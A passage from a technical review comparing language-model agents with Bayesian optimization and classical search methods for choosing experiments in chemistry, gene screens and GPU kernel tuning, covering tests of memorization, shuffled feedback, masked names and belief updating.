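| Suzuki coupling, yield | 3,696 | 94% |
| Amide coupling, yield | 648 | 91% |
| Buchwald–Hartwig amination, yield | 4,608 | 84% |
| Chan–Lam coupling, combined score | 1,920 | 59% |

On four of the six datasets, 20 random experiments usually include one within ten points of perfect, so a very good method can't beat a good one by much.

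The team tested 18 language models, six each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The prompt listed all the options and the goal, and in every round the model received the full history of results. It had to describe the trends, state a hypothesis, give its reasons and name the next experiment. The models were told never to repeat an experiment, but the software didn't enforce this. Several repeated experiments, and the models that did so frequently tended to settle early on mediocre conditions. A short check in the code would prevent the repeats, so they are a flaw in the set-up more than in the models' chemistry.

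MacKnight and colleagues ran the Bayesian methods in Atlas, a general-purpose software package, with a Gaussian process surrogate. They used three acquisition functions: expected improvement, the upper confidence bound, and probability of improvement, which scores a candidate by its chance of beating the best result so far. They ran each with two encodings, for a total of six Bayesian methods.

One encoding, called one-hot, gives every option its own yes-or-no column, so the surrogate treats any two ligands as equally different. The other uses molecular descriptors, so that similar ligands get similar predictions. Neither was reliably better, so a chemist starting a new campaign would not know in advance which to use. Descriptors helped on amide coupling, where each of 72 "conditions" combines a reagent, a base and an additive. Descriptors capture which conditions share ingredients, and one-hot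 encoding does not. But descriptors made the search worse on the Suzuki yields and the Buchwald–Hartwig data.

On the five datasets with a single objective, the best language models matched or beat all of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Anthropic models were the most consistent. (Anthropic gave the group free credits to use its models.) On reductive amination and Buchwald–Hartwig, the Anthropic and OpenAI models beat the Bayesian methods with p < 0.001 and Cliff's delta above 0.5. Cliff's delta is the probability that a random campaign of one method beats a random campaign of the other, minus the reverse probability. Without ties, a delta of 0.5 means winning 75% of such pairings.

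Cliff's delta measures how often one method beats another and ignores the margin. On reductive amination, where random picks reach a median of 99%, a method can win most pairings by only a point or two. The Buchwald–Hartwig data leave more room for improvement over random picks, which reached a median of 84%. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99%, but the older Gemini 2.0 Flash reached only 81%. The study's practical case for language models therefore rests mostly on the stronger models' results on this one dataset.

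In the Chan–Lam dataset, the two objectives are to maximize the product with one added group and minimize the by-product with two. Bayesian optimization did better here. The median scores of the Anthropic and Google models ranged from 46% to 69%, so some did worse than random picks.

The chemists had run most of these reactions about three times, and the ranking of methods depends on how one combines the repeats. Bayesian optimization leads when each reaction is scored by its worst repeat. The language models are comparable in some cases when the score is the average, and several of them lead when it is the best repeat. MacKnight and colleagues suspect that the language models put too much weight on a single high reading. Bayesian methods handle conflicting repeats by explicitly estimating noise.

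Several models did much better when the prompt included the paper that the Chan–Lam data came from. Gemini 2.5 Flash then beat the Bayesian methods even when judged by the worst repeat. But that paper is about finding the best conditions for the same reaction, so the prompt gave the models information about the answer.

The same worry applies to the other datasets. The Suzuki yields and the Buchwald–Hartwig data both appeared in *Science* in 2018, long before these models' training ended. MacKnight and colleagues reply that the models still did well on amide coupling, where the data were probably too recent to be in the training material. This is only weak evidence against pure recall. Random picks already reach 91% on that dataset, and amide coupling is one of the most common reactions in drug chemistry, so a model has plenty of general knowledge of it to draw on.

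In all six tables, the starting materials are among the options, so a search can raise its yield by picking an easy substrate. This probably also helps the language models, because chemistry textbooks explain which aryl halides react most readily. A chemist who needs a particular product can't switch to an easier substrate.

### Why rare good conditions favor prior knowledge

MacKnight and colleagues found that the language models' advantage grew as good conditions became rarer. They counted conditions as good if the result was within 5% of the best in the table. The advantage was clearest when fewer than 5% of combinations were good.

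Simple probability explains much of this. Suppose each of the model's picks is five times as likely to be good as a random pick, as with the good shortlist in the first section's example. The table shows the chance of finding at least one good combination in 20 experiments if neither method learns from its results.

| Share of combinations that are good | Random picks | Picks five times as likely to be good |
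|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 64% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

When good conditions are common, any search finds them and prior knowledge adds little. When only 1% of conditions are good, the informed search succeeds more than three times as often as the uninformed one. When only 0.1% are good, the informed search still fails nine times out of ten, so its absolute advantage shrinks again.

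A Bayesian optimizer learns as it goes, but its early results are close to those in the random column. With 20 experiments, it can't try all 24 Buchwald–Hartwig additives. Under one-hot encoding, the surrogate gives all the untried additives the same prediction, other things being equal. It needs data to tell them apart, and when most results are near zero, the early data give little information about which ones are good. A language model trained on thousands of papers on palladium chemistry can rank ligands and bases before the first experiment.

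This explanation fits the results, but the pattern comes from only six datasets, which also differ in size, reaction type and the number of options for each variable. The explanation also assumes that the prior knowledge is correct, and rarity makes it harder to recover from errors in that knowledge.

### Seven datasets and a tougher opponent

In September 2026, Akke, Yang and colleagues published a broader comparison, *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven datasets, in campaigns of ten rounds.

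| Dataset | Candidates | Tests per round | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrpB, an enzyme with four positions to vary | 159,129 | 10 | 100 |
| GB1, a binding protein with four positions to vary | 149,361 | 10 | 100 |
| Three-unit peptides that clump together | 8,000 | 5 | 50 |
| Metal mixtures that catalyse oxygen production | 2,121 | 5 | 50 |
| Direct arylation, a palladium reaction | 1,728 | 5 | 50 |
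| Aryl amination, a palladium reaction | 792 | 5 | 50 |
| Molecules for organic solar cells | 301 | 3 | 30 |

An eighth dataset, on perovskites, illustrates contamination. It has 192 candidates, and every model consistently included one of the three best in its first batch of three, before seeing any results. A random batch would include one about 5% of the time. Akke and colleagues interpreted this as memorization and dropped the dataset from the main results. For the other seven datasets, the models appeared to know the general settings but not the best candidates.

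Each language model ran in three configurations. It answered directly, reasoned before answering, or worked as an agent that could use a tool to get the competing statistical model's ranking, then accept or overrule it. All three configurations also ran with chemical names hidden, to separate memory from reasoning.

The Bayesian optimization baselines were much stronger than a general-purpose package. For each dataset, Akke and colleagues took the statistical model other researchers had published for it, already optimized on that data, and replaced it with a better one where it did badly. They ran each model with several acquisition functions, 75 times over, and used the best performer on each dataset as the baseline.

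They scored campaigns in two ways: by the best result so far, and by the share of the dataset's top 2% that the campaign had found. Both were tracked over the whole campaign as an area under the curve (AUC), so finding a good candidate early earns more than finding it late. Then they rescaled:

score = (AUC of the agent − AUC of random choice) ÷ (AUC of the best statistical model − AUC of random choice)

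Random choice scores 0 and the best statistical model scores 1. For example, if the best yield so far, averaged over the campaign, is 60% for random choice, 85% for the best statistical model and 80% for an agent, the agent scores (80 − 60) ÷ (85 − 60), or 0.8.

With full chemical names in the prompt, the reasoning models' average score had a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.82, roughly three quarters of the best statistical model's gain over random choice. No configuration reached an average of 1, which would match the best statistical model. That is a demanding standard, because the best acquisition function is chosen for each dataset after the results are known. The average of the statistical methods is a fairer comparison for someone who must choose a method in advance, but no configuration decisively beat that either.

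The language models beat the best statistical model on two datasets, the solar-cell molecules and the three-unit peptides, whose values come from computer simulations rather than a laboratory. They clearly lost on the metal mixtures, where all the models tended to begin with simple combinations of two metals. They picked these about 20% of the time, against 6% for random choice, but the best catalysts mostly contain four metals. Akke and colleagues remark that a human would probably start the same way. Starting with simple combinations is sensible, but here it led away from the best catalysts and used up early rounds of a short campaign.

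No model was consistently better than the others. Chance differences between repeated runs of the same campaign caused the most variation, followed by the dataset and then the choice of model. A laboratory that runs a single campaign and compares it with a colleague's may learn very little about which method is better.

The tool made no reliable difference to the score. *When Do LLMs Improve Bayesian Optimization?*, a 2025 comparison, found larger differences that depended on the task. On molecules, reasoning models working alone failed because they struggled with long lists of past results and with SMILES, the notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters. Agents with chemistry software and a statistical filter overcame both problems. On proteins with four positions to vary, models reasoning alone excelled, and agents did worse because they relied too heavily on their tools. So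 a tool seems to help most when the model can't read the candidates properly, but it can keep the model from using good knowledge when it can read them.

In the same comparison, models without reasoning that were trained on examples of statistical searches imitated those searches well and sometimes beat reasoning models with a fraction of the computation.

### Why the two studies disagree

MacKnight and colleagues recommend language models for hard problems with many categories and few experiments. A year later, Akke and colleagues tested newer models on problems of that kind and found no general advantage. Better models can't explain a worse result, so the difference must come from the tests.

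| | MacKnight and colleagues | Akke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Six sets of reactions | Reactions, proteins, peptides, molecules, metal catalysts |
| Bayesian opponent | General-purpose package, six versions | Mostly published models optimized on each dataset |
| Campaign | 20 rounds of 1 test | 10 rounds of 3, 5 or 10 tests |
| Score | Best result at the end | Best result and top-2% finds, over the whole campaign |

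Both studies include the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, also called aryl amination. Both tables have four ligands and three bases, though Akke and colleagues used only three aryl halides and 22 additives. MacKnight and colleagues saw their largest practical gain on this reaction, but it was not among the language models' wins in the later study. Since a model needs the same chemistry in both, the difference in results most likely comes from the competing method, along with the smaller table.

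The strength of the Bayesian optimizer used for comparison probably matters most overall. Many laboratories would use a general-purpose package whose encoding may or may not suit the problem, and a strong language model compares well with that. After years of similar campaigns, a specialist group might have a surrogate as good as one already tuned to the replayed data, but it would have had to tune it without hindsight. Most laboratories are somewhere between the two, and closer to the first when they take up a new reaction.

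The choice of datasets had a similar effect. Akke and colleagues picked their two reactions because expected improvement beat pure exploitation on them by the widest margin, so exploration helps on these problems. They also chose them over Suzuki couplings, which the models seemed to know well and which make up two of the six datasets in the earlier study. Both decisions are reasonable for a test of search ability, but they disadvantage an agent whose strength is knowing roughly what the answer is in advance.

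The effect of batch size is harder to judge because neither study varied it while holding the rest fixed. An agent that runs one experiment per round can react to every result, but one that runs five or ten has to choose them all before seeing any of their results, so it must vary its picks deliberately. That may have hurt the language models.

The scoring probably did not disadvantage the language models, at least when it tracked the best result so far. They chose their first batch from prior knowledge, while the statistical models drew theirs at random, and a score that counts every round rewards a good start. The top-2% measure is more demanding because it requires many good candidates, not just one. MacKnight and colleagues looked only at the best result after 20 experiments, when several methods had reached the maximum score.

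Running the tuned Bayesian optimizers on the earlier study's tables, or the general-purpose package on the later study's tables, would show how much of the studies' disagreement comes from the choice of optimizer. This would need no new laboratory work, because both groups have published their code and campaign records.

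## Hiding names and scrambling results: memory or learning?

A high score in a replayed campaign may come from memory, learning or both, since a good shortlist can produce many hits on its own. The model's written reasoning isn't enough to tell which, because a model can describe a trend in the data and then name the candidates it would have named anyway.

Researchers separate memory from learning by disrupting one source of information and leaving the other intact. To disrupt feedback, they shuffle the results. If an agent tests four genes and only the first is a hit, the software might report the third as the hit instead. The prompt still lists one hit and three misses, so it looks normal, but the results no longer carry any information about which genes matter. To disrupt prior knowledge, researchers mask the names, so the ligand X-Phos becomes "ligand_1".

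An agent that relies only on memory should score the same when results are shuffled but fall to the level of random choice when names are hidden, and the reverse should hold for an agent that relies only on results.

Hiding names separates memory from learning more cleanly for reactions than for genes. In a reaction table, each ligand appears in many combinations, so a good result with one ligand is evidence about every other combination that contains it, even when its name is hidden. In a gene screen, the agent tests each gene only once. A hit helps it choose other genes only if it knows which genes are related, and that knowledge comes from training. Hiding the gene names would therefore remove the benefit of both feedback and memory, so shuffling the results is the more useful test for genes.

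### Shuffled results in five gene screens

Gupta and colleagues ran the shuffling test on BioDiscoveryAgent without its search tools, using five published screens. Two measured how a gene affects production of the immune signals interleukin-2 (IL2) and interferon-gamma (IFNG). The Carnevale screen looked for genes that make immune cells resist the inhibitory signals found around tumours. The Sanchez screen measured the protein tau in neurons, and Sanchez Down counted only the genes that lowered it.

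After each round, the software shuffled the measured values and the hit labels among the tested genes. The table gives the average number of hits over five runs of 640 tests each.

| Screen | Random choice | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, true results | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shuffled results |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 23.8 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| IFNG | 26.0 | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| Carnevale | 35.0 | 43.8 | 42.0 |
| Sanchez | 32.2 | 31.6 | 33.8 |
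| Sanchez Down | 34.6 | 51.8 | 57.6 |

Claude found about three times as many hits as random choice on the IFNG screen, and shuffling the results made no difference. Averaged over the five screens, it found 53 hits with true results and 54 with shuffled ones. Random choice averaged 30, so Claude's advantage came from what it knew before the campaign. It had no advantage on the Sanchez screen, although the original BioDiscoveryAgent study had reported about 61 hits there. Gupta and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original numbers and suspect that the model had changed since then.

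The two small open models in the test, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2 7B, also did no worse with shuffled results. They are less informative because they neither knew the answers beforehand nor learned them during the test. Even with true results, Llama averaged 37 hits and Qwen 28, close to random choice.

### Whether classical methods win

Gupta and colleagues claim that classical methods beat language models. In the comparison behind this claim, they gave a linear bandit (Linear UCB) and a Gaussian process the small language models' own embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses internally to represent each gene. The classical methods therefore had no more knowledge than the language model and could do better only by making better use of the results.

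The conclusion holds for the small models. The better of the two classical methods found more hits than the language model in nine of ten comparisons. But a biologist has to choose a method before seeing the results, and which of the two classical methods was better depended heavily on the screen. The table shows both methods with Llama's embeddings, and Claude's results with true feedback. The last column comes from a second comparison, in which Linear UCB probably used gene descriptors from Achilles, a large set of laboratory screens in cancer cells.

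| Screen | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Linear UCB, Llama embeddings | Gaussian process, Llama embeddings | Linear UCB, second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 35 | 147.8 | 110 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 72 | 23 | 98 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 38 | 22.2 | 51 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 39 | 27.6 | 75 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 42 | 30 | 87 |

The Gaussian process did very well on IL2 but worse than random choice on the other four screens. Many of the IL2 hits are genes for parts of the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins. A method that tests the neighbours of each hit can find dozens of these genes, which probably explains the success on IL2.

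Claude beat both classical methods that used Llama's embeddings on three of the five screens, even though it ignored its experimental results. In the second comparison, it lost to Linear UCB on all five. Versions of the agent with a gene-search tool also lost, including one built on the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. So Linear UCB beats Claude when it has good gene descriptors, but classical methods don't always win. The same algorithm found 35, 93 or 110 hits on IL2 depending on its gene descriptors, a bigger difference than any between Claude and a classical method on the other four screens.

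### A larger test with newer models

In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) at the biotechnology company Owkin checked the shuffling result using a public Cell Painting dataset. Cell Painting is a technique that stains cells with fluorescent dyes and computes thousands of measurements from the images. Their library contained 7,975 genes that biologists had switched off one at a time.

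They chose ten of the image measurements as targets, such as the brightness of one dye in the cell nucleus. A gene was a hit if switching it off changed the target by a statistically significant amount, which happened for 1% to 2% of genes. The team ran ten campaigns per method on every target, each with ten rounds of 100 tests. Every agent saw which genes it had already tested, so the agent without results lacked only the outcomes.

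| Method | Results shown | Mean hits per campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 11.0 |
| Gaussian process | true | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | true | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | shuffled | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | true | 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a hypothesis list and extra measurements | true | 31.4 |

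Using prior knowledge alone, Sonnet 4.6 found nearly twice as many hits as random choice. Seeing true results gave it another nine hits, with gains on all ten targets, but shuffling the results removed that whole gain. This is consistent with an agent that uses both its training and its results, and chance is an unlikely explanation given the ten targets and ten repeats.

One run printed in the paper suggests how the results helped. The target had 152 hits in the library. Without results, the agent went through the same few categories of genes round after round and found 28 hits. With results, it responded to each hit by testing related genes and found 35. In round six, for example, it found TRIM28 and MDM2, which both belong to the system that tags proteins for disposal, so in round seven it tested other parts of that system and found six hits in one batch.

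The benefit of true results depended on how the hits were distributed. On one target, where the hits fell into gene families, true results raised the average from 17 to 43. On the target with the fewest hits, they raised it only from 12.8 to 14.3. Shuffled results on that target cut the average to 7.6 because the agent used its budget on relatives of genes falsely labelled as hits, so it must have been using the results it was given.

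### Proposals outside the library

Sonnet 4.5 gained only 1.7 hits from feedback, too few to rule out chance. Wainrib and colleagues conclude that only models above a certain level of capability learn from results, but their data suggest a more ordinary reason for much of the difference.

The prompt listed every gene still available and told the model to propose only from that list. With feedback, 45% of Sonnet 4.5's proposals were real genes, often from sensible families, that the library did not contain. The rate for Sonnet 4.6 was 9%. Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from zero in the first round to about 60% by the sixth. The software replaced each of these proposals with a random gene.

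By a rough calculation, most of the gap between the two models could come from failing to follow the list. A random gene is a hit about 1.1% of the time. If 450 of Sonnet 4.5's 1,000 tests were random, they produced about 5 of its 21.8 hits, and the 550 genes it chose produced about 17, a hit rate of 3.1%. If about 70 of Sonnet 4.6's tests were random, its other 930 produced about 28.5 hits, also 3.1%. The comparison somewhat favors Sonnet 4.5, because an agent's first few hundred choices are usually its best. A few lines of code that reject invalid names and ask again might close part of the gap.

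Wainrib and colleagues caution that a new model version changes many things at once, including biological knowledge and how the model handles long prompts, so they don't attribute the improvement to any one change.

### How far the Owkin result reaches

The Gaussian process in the Owkin study is a weak baseline, as the team acknowledges. It measured the similarity of genes using only a database of known interactions between proteins, and it found no more hits than Sonnet 4.6 did without seeing any results. Linear UCB gained a lot from better descriptors in the earlier study, so a classical method with better descriptors might have matched the agent here. The Owkin study is good evidence that the agent learned, but much weaker evidence that it learned better than a statistical program can.

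The software also did some of the agent's pattern-finding. It took up to the first four letters of each hit's name, counted how often each prefix occurred, and added the five most common to the prompt. Related genes often share a prefix, so this list suggested promising gene families. A short program that tested other genes with the same prefixes might have found some of the same hits, but the study has no such baseline. The agent that kept a list of hypotheses found the most hits, and its published prompt has no prefix list. But the software helped that agent too, by giving it the other image measurements that changed most for recent hits and counting which of them changed most often.

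The study covers one dataset and two models from one company. The agents received results from a table of finished analyses, so they never saw a measurement that would have changed if repeated. The dataset is also public, so the agent that received no results may have scored higher by recalling memorized answers, but memorization can't explain why shuffling the results hurt performance.

The two shuffling studies are compatible if models changed between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, gained nothing from true results, Sonnet 4.5 gained little, and Sonnet 4.6 gained a lot. The screens also differed. Wainrib and colleagues had a library less than half the size of Gupta and colleagues', but they tested an eighth of it, compared with about 3.5%. The agents in the Wainrib study therefore had more results to learn from and more rounds to use them.

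### Withholding results, and asking only once

Shuffling removes the true information but also gives the agent false information, so comparing true results with no results is a better measure of what feedback adds. In the Owkin study, the agent found 8.9 more hits with true results than with no results, and 10.9 more than with shuffled results.

*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), another study of gene screens, avoided the problem by removing the hit labels but keeping the list of tested genes. Every language model it tested found fewer hits without the labels, which extends the Owkin finding to several model families. A system trained specifically to respond to screening results did better than the general-purpose models, so those models still fail to use a good deal of the feedback.

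Akke and colleagues raise a different objection to shuffling. If a model tends to propose candidates close to those already in its prompt, shuffling the labels leaves the prompt's candidates in place, so the model's choices may change little even if it does respond to results. On this view, an unchanged score is weak evidence that a model ignores feedback. Sonnet 4.6's score fell, so this ambiguity doesn't apply to it.

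*Prior or Feedback?* (2026) gave a language model a history of attempts to tune neural operators, networks that learn to solve the equations of physics, and then moved the scores and diagnostics to different attempts. In all 18 histories tested, this changed the model's next proposal more than asking again with the original history did. In a separate test without any history, changing only the equation named in the task description doubled the median learning rate the model proposed, from 0.0005 to 0.001. So both the results and the wording of the task affected the model's choices, but these tests give little evidence of whether the choices improved.

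Feedback to the language model seems to matter less when a statistical model also receives the results. *FGSS-BO* (2026) describes an optimizer that keeps a set of hypotheses about where good settings lie. In one test, the researchers updated the hypotheses with shuffled results, while the statistical model still received the true ones. Over six paired runs on a stem-cell task, updating with true results gave a slightly better final setting and updating with shuffled results gave faster early progress, but both differences were within the range of chance.

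*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) tested a language model that could edit both the predictive model and the acquisition function of a search. Repeatedly feeding results back to the language model was no better than asking it once and keeping its recommendation. The two versions scored 0.391 and 0.390 for recovering the best candidates. The researchers note that this doesn't prove the two are equivalent, but it gives no reason to make the repeated calls.

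### Taking the names away

Akke and colleagues addressed the question by removing prior knowledge in two steps on the seven datasets of their replay benchmark.

With full names, the prompt described the task in ordinary scientific language, named every ingredient and gave chemical properties such as size and charge. With generic labels, the prompt kept the properties but described the task only as "optimize a chemical reaction" and replaced ingredient names with labels such as "ligand_1" or "base_3". Amino acids kept their real names in this version because a model can easily recognize them from their properties. The blind version removed all chemical information. The model searched for the highest-scoring combination of options such as "Lamborghini" and "birch" from categories such as cars, birds and trees. The researchers shuffled these labels between runs so that no label was consistently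 tied to high scores.

Full names and generic labels often gave similar scores. That suggests the models were reasoning from the listed properties more than recalling specific compounds.

Giving the models all the chemical information, rather than the blind version, saved about one batch of experiments in a campaign of ten. The 95% interval ran from −0.21 to 2.58 batches, so the data are compatible with a small loss as well as a substantial gain. Saving one batch is useful when each experiment takes a day, but it's far less than one would expect if the models mostly recalled the answers.

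On the replay benchmark's scale, where random choice scores 0, the reasoning models' interval was 0.63 to 0.77 in the blind version and 0.66 to 0.82 with full names. A model can't know in advance that "birch" is a good choice, so the models must have learned from their results to reach the blind scores. These were 2026 models working on tables where each option occurs in many combinations, which makes learning much easier than in a gene screen.

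### When the names do harm

On average the names helped a little, but on some tasks they made the search worse. The clearest case is direct arylation, a palladium reaction with 12 ligands to choose from, of which X-Phos is the most famous. Akke and colleagues found about 2,600 Google Scholar results for X-Phos with palladium and 13 for CgMe-PPh, the ligand that works best in this dataset. X-Phos appears 435 times in two large public collections of training text, and CgMe-PPh doesn't appear in either.

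| GPT-5.4's choices | Full names | Blind version |
|---|---|---|
| X-Phos | 63.3% | 12.3% |
| CgMe-PPh, the best ligand | 5.6% | 48.5% |

A random choice would have picked CgMe-PPh, the best ligand, 8.3% of the time, and GPT-5.4 picked it less often than that when given full names. In a fifth of its campaigns, CgMe-PPh never appeared in its reasoning. In the others, the ligand sometimes appeared as a risky unknown that might be worth exploring, but GPT-5.4 then chose something else. Qwen3.5 showed a milder version of the same bias, and the other three models did not show it clearly.

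This is the misleading-name problem from the bandit tests, except that the reputation is real rather than invented. X-Phos deserves its reputation across palladium reactions in general, and a chemist might well start with it too, but staying with it for most of a campaign harms the search.

The second case is milder, and the models partly corrected themselves. TrpB is an enzyme that makes the amino acid tryptophan. When the prompt named the enzyme, the models chose tryptophan for its variable positions 6.5% of the time in the first round, compared with 4.8% when the prompt didn't. They often justified the choice by how ring-shaped amino acids pack against the enzyme's ingredients. But tryptophan is rare among the best variants. The difference faded as results came in over the campaign, though the models kept some preference for tryptophan.

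### Benchmarks that models recognize

Masking also exposes memorized answers. When Akke and colleagues replaced the names in the perovskite dataset with generic labels but kept the properties, the models no longer consistently picked one of the three best candidates in their first batch. If the models had been reasoning from the properties, they should have kept some of that advantage.

Mathematical test functions have the same weakness. The Ackley function, a standard test for optimizers, is a bumpy surface whose single lowest point lies at the centre of the usual range. Brunzema and colleagues found that both LLAMBO and their own agent, Sara, solved it with a single proposal. They then moved the lowest point, renamed the variables and rescaled every range to run from 0 to 1. On the ten-variable version, LLAMBO finished 17.4 above the minimum, compared with 19.3 for evenly spread points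 and 4.3 for a standard Bayesian optimizer. The single-proposal solutions make the unmodified function useless as a test of search, but they don't prove recall, because a first guess at the centre can solve it without any memory of the function.

Hiding the names was not enough. Sara runs its own commands on a computer, so the team also removed anything in its working folder that could identify the task. A version of Sara without access to the surrogate recognized some functions from the pattern of its results, even after the shift. It progressed slowly until it recognized the function, then sped up sharply. It used feedback to learn which textbook problem it had, then recalled the solution from memory.

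The team therefore added functions drawn at random from a Gaussian process, which can't appear in any textbook. On those with 12 and 16 variables, Sara clearly did better with a surrogate than without one. A Gaussian process surrogate suits such functions, so the size of its advantage may not carry over to real problems.

### Common and rare programming languages

In most programming tasks the names can't be removed, because the code itself is familiar to the model. Redko and colleagues instead compared kernels that probably appear often in models' training data with kernels that probably appear rarely. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor.

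The familiar language was CUDA, Nvidia's programming language, and the rare one was TVM IR, an internal language of the TVM compiler. TVM IR appears much less often than CUDA in a large public collection of code, and the models were less certain of each next word when writing it. The agent wrote a kernel, received error messages or speed measurements, and revised it, producing up to five versions. The table gives the share of kernels that compiled and produced correct results in the first and fifth versions, averaged over two difficulty levels and two input sizes.

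| Model | CUDA | TVM IR |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% to 53% | 47% to 36% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 11% to 20% | 56% to 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47% to 64% | 65% to 50% |

Across the 12 combinations of model, difficulty and size, the CUDA rate rose in 11 and the TVM IR rate fell in all 12. Redko and colleagues conclude that feedback improves results when a model knows the language well and worsens them when it doesn't.

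The comparison has a confound, which they acknowledge. For CUDA, the model had to translate a Python program, so early versions had many errors to fix. For TVM IR, it started from a correct but slow program, so every attempt to speed it up could break it. These different starting points could produce the same pattern even if the model were equally familiar with both. A falling rate also doesn't mean the agent failed to find a better version, since software can keep the best one so far. When the best version is kept, repeated revision improved more of the TVM IR kernels than of the CUDA ones, relative to their first versions.

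Results in the rare language, TVM IR, were also no worse in absolute terms. For small inputs, about half of the first TVM IR kernels were correct and faster than the code from PyTorch's compiler, compared with almost none of the CUDA kernels.

The test of input size is cleaner because the language stays the same. Redko and colleagues tested the usual benchmark sizes and much smaller ones, for example replacing a 2,048-row matrix with a 128-row one. They compared the TVM IR agent with MetaSchedule, TVM's conventional search program, which fits a statistical model to measured speeds. The two performed about equally well at the usual sizes, but at the small sizes MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65% to 71% of cases, depending on the language model.

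A follow-up test suggests that habit is the cause. The researchers asked for three CUDA kernels at ten input sizes each and let the models choose the settings that control speed, such as how to cut the work into blocks. The models chose nearly the same settings at every size. For matrix multiplication, three values accounted for up to 78% of the kernels. Telling the models to pay attention to the input size changed nothing. The best settings depend on size, and the habitual ones made some kernels up to 1.76 times slower than necessary. When the researchers kept the code the same and let each method tune only the settings, TPE tried a much wider range of values than the language models and found faster kernels.

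## What agents believe and which candidates they choose

A campaign's final yield doesn't show how much the agent relied on memory or how widely it searched. Grams and colleagues tested models in a grid of rooms with hidden rewards. Two 2024 models, Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini, collected similar rewards, averaging 10.3 and 11.8 points, but Llama visited 57% of the rooms and o1-mini visited 88%.

Researchers examine an agent's reasoning text and its choices to see its strategy. Akke and colleagues did both for the campaigns in their replay benchmark, where the scores alone had shown no general winner.

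### Beliefs from text and from choices

For each ingredient of a candidate, such as the ligand or the temperature, Akke and colleagues estimated the probability the agent assigned to each option being part of the best candidate. They call this probability a belief.

Another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged the agents' stated beliefs from their reasoning text and expressed them as probabilities. If an agent favored X-Phos but was still considering a second ligand, the judge might assign 60% to X-Phos and 20% to the second ligand, and spread the rest over the other ten.

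They took action beliefs from the batch of experiments that the agent proposed:

belief = (number of picks that use the option + 1) ÷ (batch size + number of options)

The direct arylation reaction has 12 ligands and five tests per round. If three of the five tests use X-Phos, the action belief in X-Phos is 4 ÷ 17, or 24%. A ligand not used in any of the five tests gets 1 ÷ 17, or 6%.

Across 13,484 reasoning texts, the two kinds of belief had a correlation of 0.76. Some of this agreement may be artificial, because the text often included the agent's final picks. But the judge did not simply copy them, since in 35% of batches it gave its highest probability for at least one ingredient to an option the agent did not pick. Two other judge models gave similar probabilities in a check on one reaction.

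The method handles only one ingredient at a time, so it loses any belief about a combination, such as a temperature that works with only one ligand. Akke and colleagues left the metal mixtures out of the belief analysis because the mixtures did not fit this scheme, which leaves six datasets. The stated beliefs were also overconfident relative to the true results, and the researchers could not tell whether the overconfidence came from the judge or the agent.

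### The martingale test

Suppose an agent assigns a 60% probability to X-Phos being the best ligand. It is about to run a test that gives a high yield 80% of the time if X-Phos is the best and 40% of the time if it isn't.

- The probability of a high yield is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 64%. By Bayes' rule, a high yield raises the belief to 0.48 ÷ 0.64, or 75%.
- The probability of a low yield is 36%. A low yield lowers the belief to 0.12 ÷ 0.36, or 33%.

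The belief will probably rise by 15 points, but it could fall by almost 27. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall both come to 9.6 points, so the expected change is zero. This holds for any rational agent facing any test, because an agent that expected its belief to end up higher on average would already have a reason to raise it. Statisticians call a quantity whose expected change is always zero a martingale.

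A single campaign shows only one outcome of each test, so researchers pool many changes of belief and fit a line:

change in belief = constant + M × belief before the change

M is zero for a rational agent, because the starting belief does not predict the change. The table shows how a weak belief and a strong one change on average in three invented agents.

| Agent | A belief of 10% becomes | A belief of 60% becomes | M |
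|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 10% | 60% | 0 |
| Overreacts to results | 20% | 45% | −0.5 |
| Clings to its prior | 5% | 75% | +0.4 |

An agent that overreacts to new results discards part of its earlier view each time, so its strong beliefs tend to weaken and its weak ones tend to strengthen. If an agent instead gives too much weight to its prior, it treats each result as support for what it already favored, and its strong beliefs grow stronger.

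The test works without knowing the right answer, which is useful when nobody has found the best catalyst yet. But an agent that ignores every result also passes, because its beliefs never change and so its M is also zero.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models answered forecasting questions, considered contested opinions and judged whether a conference would accept a scientific paper, while a judge model estimated their beliefs at each step. With step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, so reasoning mostly strengthened the models' initial views. The average M was 0.04 for forecasting and 0.10 for opinions. Forecasts were less accurate when M was further from zero. The study covered how models reason on their own and left for later work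 how they respond to new outside evidence, which an agent in a laboratory receives every round.

### Correcting for misread beliefs

A judge makes errors when it reads an agent's beliefs, and these errors can make a rational agent appear to overreact. Suppose the agent's belief in a ligand stays at 50% throughout a campaign, while the judge's readings vary between 40% and 60%. A reading near either end of that range will usually be followed by one closer to 50%, so M comes out negative even though the agent's belief never changed.

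For a rational agent, the size of the false slope is:

false M = −(variance of the errors) ÷ (variance of the true beliefs + variance of the errors)

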